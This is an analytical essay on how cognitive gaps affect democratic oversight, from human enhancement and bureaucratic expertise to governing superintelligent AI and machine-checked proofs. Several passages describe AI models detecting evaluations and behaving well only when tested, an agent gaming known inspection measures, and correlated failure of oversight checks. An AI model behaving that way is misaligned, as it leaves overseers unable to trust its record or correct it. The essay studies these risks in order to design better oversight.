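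Agar also says that ordinary people should defer to sincere enhanced beings on whether the enhanced matter more, as weaker mathematics students defer to better ones. But enhanced beings would gain a great deal if ordinary people accepted that they did, whereas a mathematician gains nothing by convincing a student that 0.999... equals 1. Ordinary people also couldn't check the enhanced beings' reasoning or sincerity.

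### Whether the more able should rule

People could have equal status and liberties but unequal votes. Plato thought that a trained class of guardians should govern, an idea Robert Dahl criticised at length in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Dahl argued that governing takes moral judgement and virtue as well as technical knowledge, and that experts in one technical field have no special claim to these other qualities. For example, an engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will fail, but can't work out from that how much risk a town should accept in return for cheaper electricity. Dahl also expected power to corrupt the guardians, and cognitive enhancement alone would not prevent that.

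David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to decide. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking without having the authority to make the patient stop. Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that people can reasonably suspect any proposed class of rulers of biases that nobody has yet noticed. People would have more reason for suspicion if the rulers were enhanced and nobody else could follow their thinking.

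Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) tries to avoid this objection. Brennan argues that people have a right not to be ruled by incompetent decision-makers, rather than that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. He compares this to a defendant's right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence. He considers schemes such as extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, or a council of well-informed citizens with a veto. Enhancement would make this argument more threatening. If an enhanced majority made public policy far more complicated, a voter who is well informed by today's standards could become like a juror who can't follow the trial.

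Hélène Landemore defends democracy on the ground that it makes good decisions. Groups of people who think differently can find solutions that a group of the most able people misses, because the most able often approach a problem in the same way and get stuck at the same point. A larger group can also make up for lower individual ability. Suppose 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of choosing the better of two policies, and 11 experts each have an 80% chance. If everyone judges independently, a majority of the voters will be right 99.9% of the time, and a majority of the experts 98.8%.

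The voters' advantage depends heavily on independence. If they all took their opinions from 11 commentators, each right 55% of the time and followed by about the same number of voters, the majority would be right only 63% of the time. Sparrow makes the same objection to this defence of democracy, because most citizens rely on a few news sources. If each voter were right only 45% of the time, adding more voters would make the majority less likely to be right. Landemore's argument is therefore good against a small elite that is only somewhat more able, but weaker against a large and varied enhanced population that understands questions on which ordinary voters can only guess.

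Sparrow asks what would happen if enhancement made some people reliably more moral. A state might try to improve everyone's altruism and sense of justice, but people would probably respond to the treatment differently, and tests could identify those who had improved most. They would not have higher moral status, according to Sparrow, but they would seem to have some claim to more political power, and several theories of democracy would support it:

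- If democracy only needs voters to choose between competing elites, all the candidates could be morally enhanced.
- If its purpose is to reach correct decisions, people with better moral judgement should have more influence.
- If it depends on good public debate, the views of people who are less biased by self-interest should carry extra weight.

Rule by the morally enhanced is harder for Dahl to reject than rule by the clever, because the rulers would have the virtue he thought guardians might lack. Estlund's objection still applies, since being morally better, like being cleverer, doesn't give someone the right to rule. In practice, people would also have to agree on who was morally better. Sparrow points out that a claim to moral superiority would be hard to disprove and useful to authoritarian rulers, and he thinks the science of moral enhancement will probably fail. He sees the prospect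 of unequal power as a reason for egalitarians to oppose moral enhancement, even if that inequality would be just once it had succeeded.

### Whether enhancement would widen gaps

All these arguments assume a large gap between enhanced and unenhanced people. In 1998 Maxwell Mehlman and Jeffrey Botkin warned that unequal access to genetic technology could divide society. Francis Fukuyama later asked what would happen to political rights if some people were bred "with saddles on their backs" and others with boots and spurs. Wealthy families could buy enhancements, earn more because of them, and then buy better ones for their children.

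Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, disputes each step of the argument from this worry to a ban. He argues that enhancement might reduce inequality, because the drug modafinil seems to help people of lower ability more and may even make the most able perform worse. If an enhancement raised earnings, banks would have a reason to lend people money for it, as they do for education. If inequality did grow, governments could subsidise access instead of prohibiting enhancement. The comparison with education is less reassuring than Veit intends, because children from richer families already get better schooling and the benefits accumulate, as he admits.

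In Bognar's scenario, the gap opens even though everyone can afford enhancement, which shows that access alone would not be enough to prevent it. Those who refuse tend to have less education and less trust in institutions, so free treatment could mostly help people who were already ahead.

Enhancement might also benefit people who never use it. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, compare it with education, which many economists believe helps democracy by preparing citizens to take part in an informed way. Enhancements that made people more tolerant and better informed could do the same. Jefferson and colleagues also consider the danger that an enhanced elite would become expert at politics and use that skill for its own benefit. The outcome would depend partly on whether enhancement improved people's motives or only their abilities.

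Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry less about an elite than about a few capable people who would do harm. Even if almost everyone used enhancement well, a tiny minority might use it to build biological or nuclear weapons, and a large population is likely to include some such people. They therefore want moral enhancement to accompany cognitive enhancement. John Harris objects that people would die if cognitive enhancement were delayed until moral enhancement was available, because enhanced researchers might cure diseases sooner.

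Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay would be self-defeating, because developing moral enhancement also requires better researchers. They would first enhance only the scientists working on it, and later require anyone who wanted cognitive enhancement to accept moral enhancement too. This partly answers Harris, but it would produce a class of people both cleverer and morally better than everyone else. Sparrow thinks the case for rule by an enhanced elite would be strongest for such a class.

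### What enhancement can do now

No available method comes close to creating that class. Drugs can help healthy people stay awake and concentrate, but their effect on harder problems is doubtful. In an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2023, Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people modafinil, two other stimulants and a placebo on separate occasions, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. The drugs made people try harder but choose worse. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. The drugs therefore narrowed the gap between better and worse performers, as Veit predicted, but mainly by making the better performers do worse.

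Brain implants mostly restore abilities that people have lost. Neuralink said in September 2025 that 12 people had received its implant, which lets people with severe paralysis control a computer by thought. That year, researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that a man with motor neurone disease was communicating at home through an implant at about 56 words a minute. This is a large gain for someone who can no longer speak clearly, but it is only about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

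Embryo selection is the only one of the three that companies sell as a way to have more intelligent children. Couples having fertility treatment can pay for a genetic test that predicts each embryo's IQ and implant the one with the highest score. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 for its test and Herasight up to $50,000. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average.

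Genetic predictions have improved since then, but the possible gain is still limited. It is roughly i × r × s, where s is how much IQ varies between siblings (a standard deviation of about 11 points), r is the correlation between the predicted and actual differences among them, and i is how far the best of several embryos is likely to be above their average, in standard deviations. If r is 0.25, the gains are:

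| Embryos to choose from | i | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.1 |

Doctors usually diagnose an intellectual disability only in people whose IQ is about 30 points or more below average and who also have difficulty with everyday life. Everyone else would have to gain about 30 points before a person of average ability today fell that far behind. That is about seven times the gain a couple can expect from choosing among ten embryos. Safe editing of many genes at once could produce larger gains, but Bognar treats it as a future technology.

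AI models could bring about the demanding society in Wikler's argument much sooner, without any biological enhancement. If most people let AI models read their contracts and fill in their forms, companies and governments would have little reason to keep them short enough for a person to manage alone.

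## What democratic checks require of the people doing the checking

Long before AI models could draft documents, politicians signed some that only their officials understood. In *Bureaucracy*, written early in the 20th century, the German sociologist Max Weber said that a political master facing trained officials is always in the position of "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true of kings, presidents and parliaments, and even of a people with the power to hold referendums and remove officials. When Frederick the Great of Prussia decreed the abolition of serfdom, his officials ignored the decrees because they saw them as an amateur's passing ideas.

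Officials add to this advantage by keeping secrets. According to Weber, a bureaucracy prefers a poorly informed parliament and resists its attempts to get expert knowledge elsewhere. An absolute monarch could be weaker against his officials than a constitutional one, because he heard about his government only from them, while the constitutional monarch could also listen to public criticism. Opening the files would remove this information asymmetry, but the amateur would still have to make sense of them. One old remedy was a council of experts who argued in front of the ruler and kept one another in check.

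Weber did not think that being indispensable was enough to give anyone power, since slave economies depended on slaves, who had none. The need for experts therefore cannot alone explain how they gain control over decisions.

### Formal and real authority

The explanation in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) fits a minister and an official well. The minister has formal authority, the right to decide, and the official looks for a project worth doing. Each either learns the payoff of every possible project or learns nothing. The minister learns the payoffs with probability E and the official with probability e.

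If the minister succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the official succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could leave her with something much worse. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead. The official therefore has real authority, or effective control over the decision, with probability (1 − E)e.

| | E | e | Minister controls the choice | Official controls the choice | Nothing happens |
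|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 0.6 | 0.7 | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Wide gap | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |

The minister has the same legal powers in both rows. Whether she is worse off in the second depends on how closely the official's aims match hers. Suppose his favourite project gives her, on average, a share α of the benefit she would get from her own favourite. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect a share E + (1 − E)eα of the best possible result. At α = 0.5, this is 74% with the narrow gap and 53% with the wide one. At α = 0.95, it is 87% with the narrow gap and 91% with the wide one, so she does slightly better with the wider gap. The two rows are equal at α of about 0.87.

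In Aghion and Tirole's model, the minister can raise E, her chance of being informed, by working harder. The model also describes a cognitive gap if E is instead the chance that she can judge the projects at all, but then sharing the facts may not help her. They distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify immediately and without effort, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A 900-page risk analysis may be hard information to another specialist but soft information to the minister.

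Even an able minister can end up in the second row if she has too many officials to supervise or too little time before a decision. She also has less reason to investigate when the official is good at his job and she trusts him. Close supervision has a drawback too, because an official who expects his minister to overrule him makes less effort to find good projects. A legislature that rarely looks into an agency's work may therefore be acting sensibly.

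The official benefits from the assumption that his favourite project is always worth something to the minister, which makes approving it better than doing nothing. If his proposals did her more harm than good on average, a minister who couldn't judge them should refuse them all. She would lose the good proposals along with the bad, but refusing everything takes much less understanding than choosing between them. She would still need to know whether the official is on her side.

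### Audits and complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress can supervise agencies that know more than it does. Congress can routinely inspect their work ("police-patrol" oversight) or wait for someone to complain ("fire-alarm" oversight). Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes that Congress has tended to prefer fire-alarm oversight, which makes headlines, while routine inspection takes time and wins few votes.

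An auditor finds a fault only if she both examines the decision and recognises what is wrong with it. If she examines one decision in eight and recognises 80% of the faults in them, she finds 10% of all faults. An auditor who recognises only 10% would have to examine every decision to find as many. Examining more decisions can make up for limited ability, but only until every decision has been examined, and it doesn't help with faults the auditor could never recognise.

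Relying on complaints takes less work for the overseer because the people affected do the watching. But Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, stress that the result depends on who complains. Students complain about unexpectedly low marks but not about unexpectedly high ones. An agency's clients likewise complain when it wrongly refuses a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. An official can therefore avoid complaints by approving too many claims.

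People may also complain too much. An American appeals court judge can alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling by dissenting from it, but if her views are extreme, she may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops listening. Suppose the burden of investigating a complaint is a tenth as large as the benefit of correcting a real fault. Investigating complaints is then worthwhile only if more than one in ten is justified.

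A cognitive gap weakens oversight that relies on complaints, because people can't complain about a harm they haven't noticed. A patient whose doctor prescribed the second-best drug may recover slowly and be grateful, unaware that a better one existed. An agency that is good at predicting who will complain could also let its mistakes fall on people who won't.

Scholars disagree about how well oversight works. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that it significantly affects agencies even though Congress is poorly designed for it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, criticise both scholars who assume that experts will systematically mislead legislators and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. They use models to work out when legislators can adapt to officials' expertise and when delegating a decision amounts to abdicating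 it.

### How central banks answer to amateurs

Central banks are probably the most developed example of a democracy deliberately giving power to experts. Elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, even if it causes inflation later, so many countries let an independent bank set interest rates. Legislators keep control partly by giving the bank a target that anyone can check. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the national statistics office, not the Bank of England, measures inflation. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. The Bank also publishes minutes of its meetings, its officials answer questions in Parliament, and the government chooses the next governor.

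In October 2022 British inflation reached 11.1%. People could see without knowing economics that the Bank of England had missed its target, but it was much harder to judge how far the Bank was to blame, because energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Bank later asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he published his criticisms in 2024. Ordinary voters, the statistics office and most members of Parliament could each do their part without understanding monetary policy as well as the Bank did, but someone had to understand it that well to judge whether the Bank's excuses were good.

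These checks can also partly replace one another. Rost points out that a central bank can be obscure about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislative committee, and that politicians can replace its leaders even if its answers are poor.

### The assumption of cognitive comparability

Rost argues that democratic checks, and the political theories behind them, rest on an assumption that went unstated because it had always been true. He calls it cognitive comparability, a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. Rawls thought that political power was legitimate only if citizens could accept the reasons for it, so they must be able to follow those reasons. Pettit's account of domination requires that citizens be able to contest interference, so they must be able to recognise it.

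To test how much depends on this assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited role in government, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the role, which lapses unless they renew it, and the system at least tries to do its job. Rost then asks six questions about the arrangement.

| Requirement | Question | Rost's verdict on the superintelligence |
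|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the people it binds assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself to a body that can impose consequences? | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
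| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't do the job? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Would the rest of government keep working if it broke down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Whether the system's role is legitimate depends on whether its reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible. If it is only opaque, better tools for reading it might solve the problem. Rost expects it to be incomprehensible even when people can read it, because a system restricted to reasoning that people can follow would lose the advantage that justified its role. That goes too far, because people can often follow an argument they could never have found, and machine-checked proofs let them rely on some that they can't follow. A cognitively superior system might therefore lose little by limiting itself to decisions it can explain, at least in some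 fields.

The worry about subsidiarity is that the system's limited role would grow through extensions that could each be lawful and popular. Legislatures might give it more work because it had done well, or it might exceed its powers in an emergency and receive approval afterwards. Problems also overlap, so a system in charge of one would have reasons to take on related ones.

Rost's examples show that a formal check can be weaker than it looks. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed European Union law on the right to strike and similar collective action, enough to force the European Commission to review it. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because national governments did not support it. Roman dictators were a better example of officials giving up power. They held office for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned in 458 BC after dealing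 with a military crisis in sixteen days. But a dictator who refused to go would have faced other Romans who understood what he was doing and could punish him.

### Checks that fail together

Rost's most important claim is that a wide enough cognitive gap makes separate checks fail at the same time. Public justification, accountability and the right to contest a decision all require overseers who can judge what they see. Suppose three checks each miss a certain kind of abuse 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of cases. If they all fail exactly when the overseers don't understand what is happening, all three miss it in 30% of cases, so two of the checks add nothing.

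Critics could object that Rost has built the conclusion into the test. The six requirements come mostly from democratic theory, in which public reasons and the ability to contest power matter, and Rost applies them to a system that by definition exceeds human understanding. Rost replies that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not, and that a system's failure to meet them may also reveal a limit of the theory.

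This shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions. The failures under radical asymmetry follow from its definition, so they aren't a discovery. But Rost's analysis adds a way to sort checks by how much understanding they need. A regulator can order a company to switch a system off without knowing how it works. She needs more understanding to know when to give the order, and more still to assess the company's reasons for refusing.

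### Six arrangements for governing AI

In the companion paper, Rost asked similar questions about each of six existing arrangements and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. The gap between the AI and its overseers grows from left to right in the table. The exception is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and is included only because people often propose it as a model for AI.

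| Requirement | Sentencing tools in American courts | American regulation of AI medical devices | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AI Security Institute | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
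| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The best-known sentencing tool is COMPAS, a simple statistical model whose developer kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider COMPAS scores but required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from letting a score determine a sentence. A disclosure law would have let the court examine the tool for itself. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk as it was white defendants.

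AI companies are at the other end of the table. They write their own safety commitments, choose the tests and interpret the results. When Anthropic changed its safety policy in May 2025, some outsiders said the changes weakened it, but no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty. The companies avoid the lowest rating for corrigibility only because they can hold back their own models and have sometimes done so. California's SB 53 now requires them to report serious incidents, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

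Leaving out the IAEA, the numbers of strained or failing ratings are 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. These are thin evidence that the number rises with AI capability. The person who devised the framework was the only one to rate the arrangements. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which Rost accepts would not support even a hypothesis. The EU AI Act's place in the order is also doubtful, because it covers everything from spam filters to the most capable general-purpose models.

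Weak institutions explain the pattern at least as well. The American regulator of medical devices has authorised more than 1,250 that use AI, many of them far more sophisticated than COMPAS, and still has the fewest problems in the table. It has existed since 1906, can recall products, and can approve a range of changes to a device in advance, so that only changes outside that range need a new review. The British institute and the voluntary commitments deal with the same class of frontier models, yet one arrangement has four strained or failing ratings and the other has six, a difference that capability can't account for.

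Two of Rost's observations do seem to be about cognition. The first is that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and test samples for uranium without being cleverer than the engineers who built the plant, whereas a test of an AI model can show that it has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. The second is that frontier models can recognise tests with an accuracy approaching 80%. If a model recognised 80% of its tests and behaved well in all of those, only about twenty tests in a hundred would show how it normally behaves, and the evaluator wouldn't know which twenty.

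Rost therefore predicts that disclosure should still work for a highly capable system that doesn't react to its overseers, such as a climate model, and should work less well for a less capable system that does. If so, the size of the cognitive gap matters less than whether the stronger side uses it against the people checking. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on a larger set of cases.

### Judging by results

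Perhaps overseers don't need to follow an expert's reasoning if they can see the results. Raz's service conception of authority allows for this, because its only test is whether people serve their own reasons better by following the authority than by deciding for themselves. An amateur might be able to apply that test, though it doesn't settle who should rule, since knowing better doesn't give someone the right to decide.

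The test works well when there are many separate decisions and the right answers are soon known. Suppose one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 140 decisions to show that the better adviser beats the 60% rate. A hospital could collect that many results in a day or two from a system that reads X-rays, once it knew the correct diagnoses. The Bank of England sets interest rates eight times a year, so the same comparison would take nearly 18 years, even if someone could mark each decision right or wrong. The effects of successive decisions also overlap, which weakens the evidence further.

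The risk of rare disasters is harder to judge. If an adviser has made 300 decisions without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 1% per decision. A good record is therefore weak evidence that an adviser is safe when a single mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

The comparison also needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Researchers testing a drug can give half the patients a placebo, but economists can't observe the same country under a different central bank. They have to reason about what the alternative would have brought, and the amateur may be unable to follow that reasoning. Rost adds that a far more capable agent could change so much at once that nobody else could separate its effects from those of other causes.

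An agent that knows how its overseers will judge it can also raise its score without doing the job well. Suppose a service has ten important features and the agent has time to do six well. If it knows which three features inspectors will measure, it can do those three well, neglect the rest and score 100%. If the inspectors instead pick three at random after the work is done, an agent that did six well scores 60% on average, which matches the share of features it did well. Surprise inspections protect a weaker overseer, as tossing a coin protects a player in matching pennies, because the stronger side cannot predict the choice.

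But inspectors can only draw from features they know how to measure. If they can measure five of the ten, the agent can do those five well, score 100% on any draw and spend the rest of its time on whatever it likes. Adding more measures would help, but choosing good ones requires some understanding of what the service is for and how it can go wrong. Rost warns of a regress, in which the superior agent may be the only one able to tell whether the measures still capture what people care about.

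So people can still apply Raz's test despite a large cognitive gap, but only to some kinds of work. The test favours giving an AI system narrow, frequent tasks with results that outsiders can measure. Long-term strategy is a poor candidate for delegation, for the same reasons that a company's ten-year plan was hard to assess.

### Whether voters ever followed the reasoning

Democracy does not require citizens to understand what their government is doing, since it has long survived without that understanding. Cameron and Gordon point out that few people have time to research how their representative voted, and that fewer still could say whether a particular law had made them better off. This seems to be a serious problem for Rost's claim, because the gap in understanding between a typical voter and a finance ministry is already wide.

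Voters can rely on other people to monitor politicians for them. An election challenger has a strong incentive to search an incumbent's record for mistakes, and incumbents who expect this may avoid making them. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that inattentive citizens control their legislators in this indirect way. Cameron and Gordon agree that challengers can tell voters a great deal, but only if voters can confirm what they hear with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss the accusation as fake, and voters will often ignore it.

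Showing voters more of what politicians do doesn't always help them. If voters can see a politician's actions but not the consequences until much later, the politician may choose a popular policy knowing it won't work. In that case, hiding some actions from voters can lead to better decisions. Publishing a record is therefore safest when the people reading it can judge it.

Citizens have ways to choose between experts they can't follow. Goldman suggested looking at how well each expert answers rivals, what other experts think, how accurate each has been, and whether either has a conflict of interest. All four depend on a community of experts who can catch one another's mistakes. Rost argues that frontier AI has no such community. This is slightly overstated, because several companies build models of similar ability, and one company's model can be used to criticise another's. However, models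 with similar training may make the same mistakes, and a citizen would need some reason to think that the models weren't cooperating.

Democratic theory therefore needs a weaker assumption than the one Rost describes. Most citizens can understand far less than those who govern them, as long as someone understands enough to check the government, that person has a reason to speak up, and citizens can tell whether to believe them. Central banks meet these conditions, and COMPAS could easily have met them. A superintelligence might not, because the challenger, the journalist and the staff economist would be as far behind it as everyone else.

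### Rule by algorithm

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher warned of "algocracy", in which computer systems structure public decisions that people can neither take part in nor understand. He argued that these decisions could lack legitimacy even though they might be better than before. He considered several ways of coping, including human review and enhancing people's minds, but doubted that any would be enough.

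The Stimson Center's 2026 essay *Don't Tread on Me* similarly argues that AI makes power in the United States "illegible to the public". One of its examples is a policing programme in Florida. Software flagged residents as likely offenders, and officers then visited them repeatedly and fined them for things like overgrown grass. A former officer said the aim was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". The *Tampa Bay Times* exposed the programme in 2020, and a lawsuit ended it in 2024.

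This case partly counts against the essay's argument. The residents did not need to understand the software, because they could see the police at the door and had a newspaper and a court to take the matter further. The process still took years. The outcome would have been less certain if the software had quietly refused people loans or jobs, because they might never have known they had anything to complain about.

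The Stimson Center also worries about the human side of the gap. It cites research in which people who relied on AI uncritically became worse at solving problems and remembered less, though prompting them to reflect on the answers could improve their critical thinking. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E could fall because overseers lose practice, even if the systems they oversee stop improving.

Its main remedy is a federal law requiring an identifiable person to review every life-altering decision made with AI and record the reasons for approving or rejecting it. This would give people someone to appeal to. The reviewer's control over the decisions would depend on her workload and her ability to judge the cases. An official reviewing 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, and if she can form her own view of only one in ten, the AI system determines the outcome of most of the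 rest.

One way to measure reviewers' real authority over an AI system is to count how often they overrule it. Aghion and Tirole suggest this measure for organisations, but warn that a subordinate may hold back proposals he knows his superior will reject. A reviewer who never overrules an AI may therefore be approving whatever it produces, or she may be so effective that it proposes only what she would accept. An auditor could tell these cases apart by slipping some deliberately bad recommendations into her files and seeing whether she rejects them.

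## Checking results one could not have worked out

A reviewer with six minutes for each file could do much better if every recommendation came with a quick way to check it. Some answers are much quicker to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions to reach 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit number, and a laptop can confirm their answer in a fraction of a second.

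A completed Sudoku is also easy to check, by looking once at each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes. But if an adviser claims that a puzzle has no solution, the only evidence may be a long record of every attempt that failed. A weaker reasoner can therefore often check a solution an adviser has found, but has more trouble checking a claim that none exists.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a formula that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, which credits the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture held that if a function made of polynomials stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, it never sends two different points to the same place. Alpöge's function sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

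- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

For (1, −1, 5), 1 + xy is zero, so the new coordinates are 0, −1 + 3 = 2, and 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. For (0, 2, −16), they are −16 + 16 = 0, 2 and 0, so both points land in the same place. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* gives the stretching factor as −2 everywhere. Confirming that takes more algebra but no ingenuity.

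### A proof that experts accept without reading

The research organisation Epoch AI points out that most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, and no single object can settle them.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was one of these. It concerned polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. An ant on a cube can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most three edges. The conjecture held that, for any polytope, the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, because its textbook form moves along edges from corner to corner. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls an open online project he ran in 2010 that tried to settle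 the conjecture but neither proved nor disproved it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof.

Nobody can check this result by building the polytope and counting its edges. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports an AI model's figure of about 10^(10^19) dimensions for the smallest polytope in the proof. Huiberts, an expert on the simplex method, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

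Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step must follow by fixed rules from an axiom, a definition or an earlier step, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. This checking takes no insight, and it works the same however clever or honest the proof's author is.

This works even for proofs that no person could read. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude and released in November 2026, is about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading a line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. Two Lean organisations certified it within a day, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. They used several kernels, including some written in other programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*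 explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. This precaution is sensible, because Lean's developers had to fix a flaw in the main kernel in July 2026.

### What people still have to judge

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". For the Hirsch result, somebody has to read the formal theorem and every definition it uses, including those of polytope, edge and walk. If the definition of a walk had allowed only uphill steps, for example, a correct proof could still have left Kalai's question open.

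*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which an AI system changes "odd" to "prime" while translating a sentence into Lean. Lean may accept the result because it has no access to the original sentence.

Such mistakes are not rare. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared 494 machine-written formal statements with the 20 research papers they came from. Lean had accepted proofs of all 494 statements, but 21 did not match their source papers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a library of open problems written in Lean, has corrected 291 statements.

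A formal statement can also match its source and still not capture the intended problem. In November 2025 an AI system proved a Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the discussion recorded in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement. Erdős had sometimes left out a condition when he posed the problem, and the AI system had proved the version without it, which was much easier.

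It helps if the weaker side writes the statement to be proved. The Lean manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and recommends that someone trustworthy write the theorem in a separate file before anyone submits a proof. A program then checks that the submission proves exactly that theorem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, so they could not have tailored it to the proof.

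Readers also have to notice how much of a result the check covers. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis establishes a slightly slower speed for solving 3-SAT than the written paper does, though still enough to refute the hypothesis. In December, OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean had verified that one exotic sphere exists, but not that there are infinitely many. Readers can't judge the unchecked parts by how competent the writing seems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians could once be recognized by their bad writing, but that AI "has broken that signal".

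Finally, people have to decide what a true theorem means for them. Huiberts thinks the Hirsch result has little practical relevance, because real programs for the simplex method use many tricks and don't follow the edges exactly. A company that schedules its lorries with such a program can keep using it. Lean can't help with this judgement, which takes someone who knows how the programs work.

### Decisions without a short proof

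A chess move can be correct even when there is no short way to show it. Barak and Edelman use the example of an engine that sacrifices its queen because it has a good answer to every reply, then to every reply after that, and so on. Suppose the opponent has 30 possible replies at each turn and the engine gains from the sacrifice only after ten turns. The engine needs only one answer to each reply, but a full justification still covers 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. Checking them at one line a second would take a person about 19 million years.

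A ten-year economic policy is harder to check than a chess move, because chess has a complete list of legal replies and a rule for deciding who has won. Nobody can list everything that companies, voters and foreign governments might do in response to a tax reform, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded even after the ten years are over. A proof about a mathematical model of the economy would show only what follows from the model's assumptions.

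Many political decisions have a part that is easy to check and a part that isn't.

| Decision | What a weaker judge can check | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing electoral districts | Whether each district is in one piece and has about the right population | Whether the map is fair |
| Buying vote-counting software | A machine-checked proof that the program follows the counting rule | Whether the formal rule matches the law |
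| Reforming pensions | Whether the costs follow from the assumptions | Whether birth rates and wages will behave as assumed |
| Going to war | Some of the facts offered in support | What the enemy and other countries will do |

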